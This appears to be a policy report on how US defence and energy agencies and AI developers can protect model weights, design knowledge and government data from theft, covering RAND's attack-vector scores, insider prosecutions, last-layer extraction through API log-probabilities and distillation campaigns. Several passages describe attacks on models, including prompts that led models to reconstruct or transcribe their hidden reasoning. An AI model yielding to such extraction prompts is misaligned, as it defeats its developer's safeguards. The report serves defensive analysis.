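# How the US Defence and Energy Departments and commercial AI developers can keep models and sensitive data from adversaries

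## The models and data at stake

The US Defence Department and the US Energy Department run artificial intelligence (AI) models from private companies on networks that carry military secrets and in laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Foreign intelligence services could target both the models, which cost their developers a great deal to build, and the government's own data, which staff type into the models or use to train them. An adversary can steal either directly, and can sometimes reconstruct it from a model's answers without access to the original files. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered both departments to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced American AI.

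### What a model is, and what it means to have one

The models at issue are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Three English words make about four tokens. Training starts with an architecture, a fixed mathematical structure, filled with random numbers. A training program feeds in text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program slightly adjusts every number in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. The final numbers are the model's weights.

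The weights are stored on disk as an ordinary file. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so nobody will discover a theft by finding the file missing.

Inference, or running a finished model, means loading the weights into suitable chips and computing an answer to a prompt. It costs very little compared with training. In its study of how to protect weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and an inference cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of answers. The figures describe an old model, but the gap between them explains why anyone would steal weights, since a thief avoids the cost of training. To run the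 stolen weights, a thief needs only suitable chips and the model's architecture, and RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

Most customers never hold the weights of the models they use. They send prompts to the developer's machines through an application programming interface (API) and get answers back. The developer can log each request, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these controls, and can also retrain it until it no longer refuses any request.

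Developers who sell access this way keep their weights closed. Others publish theirs for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight". RAND observes that once a model is public, securing any particular copy has no further value. The Defence Department wants suppliers of both kinds. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called open-source suppliers "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

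A customer who wants a model to know a specialised subject can fine-tune it, which means training the finished weights further on a smaller set of documents. This takes far less computing than the original training run. It produces either a new weights file or a small companion file that adjusts the original, and either file contains some trace of the documents. A document pasted into a prompt affects the answer to that one request but doesn't change the weights. However, the operator's logs may keep the text, and if somebody later trains a model on those logs, some trace of it can enter the weights.

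### The departments and the developers

The Defence Department has also called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order, but formally changing its name requires an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

The office that leads the spread of AI through the department was for years called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). A presidential order of September 2026 had required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term does not refer to any new technology, and the office's programmes and contracts continue as before. But outsiders may find it harder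 to see who runs them. Vincent reports that the office's website now lists only two officials, and that spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence.

Before the renaming, CDAO's *Organization* described the office's mission as accelerating the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. In July 2025 the office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). It also launched GenAI.mil, a site where military, civilian and contract staff can use commercial models for unclassified work.

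Much of the work of protection falls to the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defence Department that intercepts foreign communications and helps to secure the government's classified systems. The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023, after an NSA study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge (Schneier, *NSA AI Security Center*). The centre has since been renamed, and the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes its work as keeping AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". This covers training data as well as models, and so includes both the government's secrets and the developer's property. General Timothy Haugh, a former NSA director, said that protecting intellectual property was one area where the centre could be useful, in remarks published on the 315th Airlift Wing's website.

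The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, nearly all of them run by contractors. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, looks after the country's nuclear warheads, relying on three of the laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Most of the others do largely unclassified science, often with visiting researchers from universities and abroad. Under NSPM-11, the Energy Secretary is to use the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for applying AI to research, to develop AI for national security work, partly with private companies.

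The commercial side includes more than the companies that train models. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle rent out the computers on which other firms' models often run, and NVIDIA designs most of the chips. A model can therefore reach the government through a company that did not build it. The developers built their businesses by selling to the public and do not need security clearances for most of their engineers, yet they now hold something that foreign states want. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, concludes that no single company can deal with threats on that scale alone. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI laboratories and could gain from the paper's recommendations.

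### Classified information and the clouds that hold it

US rules classify information as Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. To read any of it, a person must have a clearance at the right level and a need-to-know, which means that their current work requires that particular information. For example, a submarine engineer with a Top Secret clearance may not read a list of informants, because the engineer's work doesn't require it. Nuclear weapons information comes under a separate law, which makes it secret from the moment anyone produces it.

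Fine-tuning a model on sensitive documents makes need-to-know access hard to enforce. A document store can check each reader's permission for a folder before opening it, but training spreads the documents' content across the model's weights, where no one can block a particular user from a particular document. Anyone who can query the model therefore has some chance of extracting any of that content. A system that keeps the documents outside the model and retrieves them on request can still check permissions, which is a good reason to prefer that design where it meets the need.

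Classification levels apply to information. For the cloud computers that store and process the information, the Defence Department uses a second scale, the Impact Levels. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, from the Defense Information Systems Agency, sets out four of them:

| Impact Level | What the cloud may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Information that the department has approved for public release, and some that needs minimal access control |
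| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy keeps out of general circulation |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

STIG Viewer's *V-259887* (2025) requires a Level 6 cloud to run on dedicated infrastructure, not shared with ordinary customers, in a facility approved for classified work at that level or higher.

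Level 7 is less clearly defined. Breaking Defense calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. The January 2025 guide for cloud providers (DoD, 2025), which outsiders can read, sets out what a Level 6 cloud must provide but does not cover Level 7. An early edition had a section on clouds above Secret, but the department removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

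### Exposure in both directions

Secret networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, so their users cannot use a model hosted in a developer's commercial data centre unless someone brings the weights inside. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* names eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to deploy their AI in Level 6 and Level 7 environments. Each installation of a closed model there adds a copy of a trade secret, often on machines that the developer does not own, run by administrators it did not hire. A classified facility probably guards the weights better than many offices would, but the developer has to take much of that on trust.

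Government users also enter data into the models. In GenAI.mil's first five months, more than 1.3 million people used it and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to the Department of War. After nine months the department counted more than 1.7 million users, out of a workforce of more than 3 million. CDAO says the site is certified for Level 5, so nothing classified should pass through it. Someone who studied tens of millions of work questions from soldiers and officials would still learn a lot about the department's shortages and plans. Whether any of this data reaches a model's weights depends on what the operator may keep and whether anyone may train on it.

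Both flows are likely to grow. NSPM-11 also orders the two departments and the intelligence agencies to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" that users can reach from several separate secure networks. Agencies that share a model don't each have to build their own, but sharing also creates more copies of the model and lets more people query it.

### One model, four losses

Suppose the Navy licenses a closed model from a commercial developer and fine-tunes it on ten years of Secret maintenance reports from its destroyers. The reports record which pumps fail, how long each repair takes and which ships went to sea with a fault the crew could not fix. The model runs in a Level 6 cloud. A dockyard engineer describes a vibration in a gearbox and gets back the likely causes, the parts to order and how many days similar repairs have taken. A foreign navy would want to ask the model how many destroyers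 could sail next week.

This model's weights file has, in effect, two owners, because its general ability to read and reason came from the developer's training run and its knowledge of particular gearboxes came from the Navy. Under US rules, material derived from a classified source carries that source's marking, so the safe course is to treat the file as Secret. The developer's engineers would then need clearances to inspect it. The Navy would presumably have no right to give it to the developer's competitors.

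If an intruder or a dishonest administrator copies the file, the theft harms both owners. Even if they change their passwords afterwards, the adversary can still run the model on its own machines, with no log and no limit on the number of questions, and can spend months extracting the reports from it.

A rival can acquire the developer's skill without stealing the model file, by sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and the imitation can only be as good as the answers allow. The rival does not need the Navy's version, because the developer sells answers from the same underlying model to the public through a service that is far easier to reach than a Secret network. The Navy's clearances and guarded buildings therefore do almost nothing to prevent this loss.

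Someone who wants the reports a model was trained on cares little how capable the model is. Language models sometimes memorise passages of their training text, and a well-chosen prompt can extract them. A single answer could reveal a Navy ship's repair history even if the developer loses nothing, and the person asking could be a cleared user with a valid login but no need to know.

The developer never needs to share its design notes with the Navy, and they contain nothing about destroyers. They cover the architecture, the recipe for preparing training data and the record of which experiments failed. RAND judges the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is much smaller, more people need it for their work, and an engineer can memorise it. Anyone who obtains the notes still needs chips, data and money for a training run, but can use the notes to build later models as well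 as this one.

A defence against one of these losses may not work against another. Encrypting the file on disk does not hinder a user who queries the model, and a cap on queries does not hinder an engineer who takes what they know to a new employer. One loss can also lead to others, since a thief with the file can distil the model or search it for reports without being monitored. If the Navy started with an open-weight model, the developer would already have released the original weights, though perhaps not the training recipe. The fine-tuned version would still hold ten years of Secret reports, so the Navy would have to guard it just as closely.

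## Theft of model weights and design knowledge

Weight theft means obtaining a copy of a model's weights, complete enough to run, without the owner's permission. The stolen model has the same weights as the original, so it behaves identically. An engineer who is allowed to work with the weights still commits theft by sending them to a friend without permission.

Someone who misuses a model through its normal interface does not obtain its weights. If a fraudster gets a chatbot to write scam letters, the developer still controls every copy of the model and can close the fraudster's account. A rival who distils the model does not take a file either, but RAND's 2024 study included distillation because the study's scope was "theft, copying, or mimicry".

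Design knowledge is a separate target from model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include new architectures, better ways of cleaning training data and methods that make a finished model run faster. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets, computing power and anything already public.

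### Hard cases

A language model passes each prompt through a stack of layers, so a thief who has only half of them can't run it. But the thief may still be copying the rest, since a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to copy at one megabyte a second. Some fine-tuning produces a small companion file that does nothing by itself, though if the Navy had fine-tuned an open-weight model this way, a thief would need to steal only that file, because anyone could download the rest. A sensible test of a partial theft is whether the stolen part makes a working model when combined with what the thief can get anyway.

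By that test, weights without the software to run them still count, because competent engineers can write the software once they know the architecture. Encrypted weights do not count without the key, because they are unusable.

A developer loses less when an old model is stolen than when a new one is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend held, matching a two-year-old model from scratch would take about an eighth of the original computing, so stealing it would save a thief only that much. Any government documents that the old model has memorised don't lose their value at the same rate. For example, a ship's structural weakness may stay secret, and useful to an enemy, for as long as the ship sails.

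An employee might also publish weights because they believe everyone should have them. The owner loses control just as completely as in a sale, so the definition of theft shouldn't depend on motive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat insights the same way, counting an insider with legitimate access who passes them to an unauthorised party as acting "without authorization". If the company's leaders decide to publish, it isn't theft, even if the decision is unwise.

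### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could realistically get closer to a developer's model weights. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and looked for evidence that somebody had used each suggested method in a real attack. They included a method if they found such evidence, if several experts vouched for attacks that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work. Outsiders can check most of the entries, but not those that rest on private testimony.

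RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* then sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, according to their people, time and money. These levels describe individual operations, so one country can run operations at several levels. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few they most want to succeed. The experts estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector. The last column below shows how many of the 38 vectors they gave a better than 80 per cent chance of success.

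| Grade | Size of the operation | Who might run it | Vectors above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 0 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | 0 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
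| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 9 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 20 |

RAND puts a lone employee in the same grade as a crime syndicate because a solid defence against either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ.

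The 38 vectors fall into nine groups. The next table gives one example from each, with its scores. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points.

| Group | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about (a "zero-day") | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
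| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | Planting a deliberate weakness in a security product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding another, less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | Writing a prompt that makes the machine running the model execute commands | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
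| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorised physical access | Planting a small portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | Compromising equipment or services that the company buys | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Attackers often start somewhere other than the system they want. In one of RAND's examples, attackers reached the retailer Target's customer data by first breaking into the firm that serviced its heating and ventilation. In another case, attackers put keystroke-recording software on the personal computer of an employee at LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, and used what he typed to get into the company's systems.

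Two rows apply directly to the Defence Department. Isolating a network greatly reduces the risk from routine state operations, which have a 20 to 40 per cent chance of reaching it, but top-priority operations have a 60 to 80 per cent chance. Installing a model on such a network also creates another copy. If any copy is less well protected than the rest, the experts expected even a routine state operation to exploit it more than 80 per cent of the time.

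### How far to trust the scores

A score of 4 means that an attack has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of bringing the attacker closer to the weights, not necessarily of obtaining them. RAND assumes that the victim is an average technology company with only commonplace security. A full theft usually takes several steps. With three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the whole attempt would work about one time in three. But attackers can try repeatedly. An operation with a one-in-five chance of success, tried independently against ten companies, would succeed at least once nearly nine times in ten.

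The scores are also less precise than whole numbers suggest. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or general remarks, which the researchers merged into what they call a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical break-ins, supply chains, human spies and other methods that fewer attackers use. They also agreed less about state attackers than about amateurs and criminals, so the scores for foreign intelligence services, which matter most to the two departments, are the least certain.

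Expert judgement of this kind is useful for ranking threats. The scores strongly suggest that a developer should worry more about a bribed employee than about an armed break-in. They can't show how often anyone steals weights, or how likely a particular developer is to lose them this year, because nobody has a list of real thefts to check the estimates against.

RAND warns that the estimates may be too low, because states keep their best methods secret and many of its government interviewees knew of attacks that never became public. The estimates could also be too high, because people who work in security spend their careers studying attacks that succeeded, and some interviewees might gain from larger security budgets. The scores date from 2024, and RAND marked seven of the vectors, including all five AI-specific ones, as liable to change very rapidly.

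### Why design knowledge is harder to contain

The large size of a weights file makes it easier to protect, because a developer can keep it on a few servers and watch for terabytes leaving the building. A design insight, however, may fit in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak "via an overheard phone call". They see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

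Insights also exist in many places. A training recipe may be in the source code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who devised it, and each can leak in a different way. Engineers need to read the recipe to do their work, but most people who use a model's weights don't need to read the weights themselves, so the company can let them run the model through an interface that makes copying the weights difficult.

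Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept RAND's nine groups and listed 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from the study of weights. Six are new, including former employees, people who draw out secrets in conversation, and strangers who read a laptop screen over its owner's shoulder. These three could expose design knowledge, but none would give a thief a two-terabyte file of model weights.

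Twenty experts took part in this study's workshop in May 2025, half in person in San Francisco and half remotely in their own time. They judged several of the vectors feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They were most worried about human intelligence, including employees who unintentionally give away secrets, for example at a conference or a party. This evidence is more limited than the earlier study's because the panel was smaller and its members gave only yes-or-no answers on feasibility, which the researchers converted into a five-point scale.

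A stolen insight can be worth little. A competitor may find the same thing independently within weeks, and a thief without enough chips or engineers may be unable to use it, though they could sell it to someone who can. Insights are especially attractive to a country short of chips, since better methods reduce the computing each model needs. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite public reports that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing, thanks partly to better algorithms. They don't suggest that DeepSeek stole those algorithms.

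The two kinds of theft also overlap, because someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. But the training recipes stay with the developer, so an adversary who wants them has a better target in the developer's ordinary offices, where the Defence Department's guards and clearances don't apply.

### The public record

The International AI Safety Report, an international expert review of the science, stated that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true in late November 2026. However, RAND counted one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked irretrievably by early 2024, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The two statements are compatible if "theft" covers only break-ins, but the definition used here also includes unauthorised disclosure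 by someone who holds a legitimate copy.

The two most prominent recent prosecutions concern other secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). The jury found that he had taken more than 2,000 pages about the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models, including designs for its AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The chip designs aren't algorithmic insights as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them, but parts of the software arguably are.

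Ding had legitimate access to the material he took. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading it to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded it to his own computer. By then he had founded a company in China, and while he was there promoting it, an intern used his badge at Google to make him appear to be at work. A document he circulated for the company described Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

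In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States has since imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him. Google's loss was the same whatever Ding's motive, and less than a year in prison may not deter an engineer whose knowledge is worth millions to a foreign company.

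The other case hasn't come to trial, so prosecutors' claims remain allegations. On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Staff had found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He is charged with intercepting oral communications. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

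Prosecutors say OpenAI executives met government officials in that room around the time someone installed the recorder, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. If so, the recorder may have exposed the government's confidential information as well as the company's, in a building the government doesn't guard.

A court filing of 23 November added to the allegations. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that investigators found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Many of these include discussion of "what may be trade secrets". Prosecutors also say that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. They say the recorder was installed on 28 September. If their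 account is right, many of the recordings were made before then, and he had been recording for weeks before OpenAI noticed.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. The original complaint didn't allege spying. In October prosecutors left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported that his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

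If prosecutors prove everything, this will be a case of an insider using a small recorder to steal confidential plans and possibly design knowledge. It won't be a case of weight theft, because a recording of a meeting wouldn't capture the trillion numbers that make up a model's weights. In 2024 RAND's experts estimated that OC3 attackers, a grade that includes insiders, had a 60 to 80 per cent chance of planting a portable device.

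### What an absence of confirmed cases proves

Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner can learn of a theft only from logs, an informant or the thief's later behaviour. A foreign intelligence service that runs the model secretly on its own machines gives the owner few signs of the theft, and a developer that does discover a theft has commercial reasons not to disclose it.

How much the absence of known cases proves depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose someone starts by putting the chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights at 50 per cent. If nine in ten such thefts would have come to light by now, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent. If only two in ten would have, it should fall only to about 44 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, but RAND gives reasons to think it is low for thefts by states. It says that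 most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. It also cites a finding that the median time between an attacker discovering a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the product's maker, and someone else detecting it was five years.

The record is more reassuring for other thieves. Anyone who posts weights online makes the theft public immediately, and an extortionist has to contact the victim, so a long period without such cases is decent evidence that they are rare. The size of the file also gives a developer a chance to catch a theft under way, but only if someone is measuring what leaves the network. A company's statement that it has no indications of stolen weights is only as reliable as its monitoring, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

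## Rebuilding a model from its answers

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour by sending it queries and studying the answers. Anyone with an account can send queries, so an attacker doesn't need to break in or bribe an employee.

The most complete result would be a copy of the model's exact parameters, the numbers that the developer keeps on disk. A model with different parameters that gives the same answer to every prompt would be about as useful to a thief. With today's large models, people instead get a cheaper model of their own that has gained some of the original's skills.

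*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) uses "fidelity" for a copy that gives nearly the same output as the original on every input, and "accuracy" for one that performs as well on some set of tasks. Two models that each diagnose 90 per cent of gearbox faults have the same accuracy, but they may fail on different gearboxes. Accuracy is enough for an adversary who wants a useful tool, but one who wants to predict exactly when the Navy's model will be wrong needs fidelity.

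### Copying the last layer

Earlier researchers had copied whole networks almost perfectly, but only small ones with a simple design. They changed an input number very slightly and observed how the output changed. This doesn't work on language models, which are far larger and take tokens as input rather than adjustable numbers. Carlini and colleagues started with the model's last layer instead, and were the first to extract exact parameters from a commercial language model.

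A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's hidden width. The last layer holds a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies each weight in that token's row by the matching number in the hidden state and adds up the results. A further formula turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much longer than the hidden state. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Each answer therefore contains 32,000 scores but at most 8,192 independent pieces of information.

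Suppose a model knows only four words and has a hidden width of two:

| Word | Weights in the last layer | Scores for prompt A, hidden state (1, 1) | Scores for prompt B, hidden state (1, −1) | Scores for prompt C, hidden state (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ship | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| port | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| fog | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| tide | 2, −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the scores, not the weights or the hidden states. But in every row, the score for C is twice the score for A plus the score for B. A similar rule will hold for any other prompt, because every hidden state is a mixture of the first two. No matter how many prompts the outsider sends, they will never find a third independent list of scores, so the hidden width must be two. In mathematical terms, the width is the rank of the table of scores.

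The columns for A and B are also a scrambled copy of the last layer. In each row, the A score is the sum of the two true weights, and the B score is the first weight minus the second. An outsider who knew this rule could unscramble the weights, but no further queries would reveal it, because a model with the scrambled weights and matching changes to its earlier layers would give exactly the same answers. The attack therefore recovers the last layer only up to a linear transformation, which here means an unknown two-by-two table of numbers.

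Computers round their arithmetic, so in practice the researchers look for the point where the remaining variation between answers shrinks to rounding error. They tried this on six open-weight models, and for five of them the estimated width was off by at most one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with a width of 768, for which the attack gave 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

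No commercial API returned the whole list of scores. But OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, which are calculated from the scores, for the five likeliest tokens. It also had a "logit bias" setting that let customers raise or lower the score of any token. Together, these let the researchers work out the rest of the list. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 for $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the full last layers of those models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish them.

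The last layer is only a small part of a model. If it measures 8,192 by 100,000, it has about 819 million parameters, or about 0.08 per cent of a model with a trillion. The researchers saw "no obvious methodology" for reaching the layer before it, because the operations there are not linear, so the algebra no longer works. But the width gives a competitor a clue to the model's total size.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. Removing the bias setting would stop the attack, but programmers have legitimate uses for it, such as limiting a model's answer to a fixed list of words. Developers can instead block customers from using the setting and seeing probabilities in the same request, which restricts customers less and makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Developers can also add random noise to the scores, but this makes the scores less useful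 to everyone.

### How distillation works

Distillation needs only text, not these scores. It trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student is usually a model already trained on ordinary text, because the teacher's answers alone would be far too few to teach it a language.

Suppose a company wants its student to write better software. It writes a large number of programming tasks, or gets a model to write them, and sends them to the teacher. Then it filters the answers, for example by running each program and discarding those that fail. Finally, it trains the student in the ordinary way to predict each token of the teacher's remaining answers.

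The company can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts at a task against a list of criteria. Further training then makes the student more likely to produce the kind of answer that earned a high grade. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means training on rewards instead of examples.

Many recent models write out their intermediate steps, called reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a model is asked how long a ship can sail if it has 60 tonnes of fuel, must keep 10 in reserve and burns 4 an hour. A student model trained only on the answer, 12.5 hours, has to discover by trial and error that it should subtract before dividing, while one trained on the working can learn each step directly. Developers therefore usually show customers a summary of the reasoning and hide the full text.

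Distillation can be useful with only a few thousand answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports this example from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents. Reuters found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

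Rebuilding a model this way is also cheap. If the average answer is 2,000 tokens long and a million tokens cost $10, 16 million answers cost $320,000, a tiny fraction of what developers spend to train a leading model. The buyer still has to pay for the student's original training, and the student won't learn skills that the answers don't show.

### The campaigns that developers reported

Anthropic published the most detailed report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, in February 2026. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Many of the prompts concerned agents, models that carry out a task in several steps using software tools.

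| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought | Basis for the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; harmless-sounding replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests, which Anthropic traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Data attached to the requests, which matched public profiles of senior staff |
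| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use | Request data and infrastructure, with timings that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which produces reasoning text for training even if the real reasoning stays hidden.

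Anthropic says it made each attribution with high confidence, and that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. But it didn't publish the records behind the attributions, so outsiders can't check them. The company also competes with the firms it accuses and has lobbied for chip export controls, which it says distillation undermines. The MiniMax account is the most persuasive, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

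Google had reported a smaller campaign earlier the same month. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It didn't name a culprit, but attributed such attempts in general to companies and researchers "all over the world". It said it had not seen the state hacking groups it tracks attack frontier models directly.

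OpenAI also sent its complaint to the House committee on competition with China in a February memo. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically, and that accounts linked to them had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News.

In July the operators of a distillation campaign tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI encrypts this reasoning and sends the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request so that OpenAI needn't store it. The model can read the block, but the customer can't. In one method, the operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to transcribe it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation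 campaign* explains that nobody broke the encryption or got into a database.

OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company later found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had shut out by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that a single actor was behind all of it. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI also gave no success rate, so we can't tell from the number of requests how much reasoning the operators obtained.

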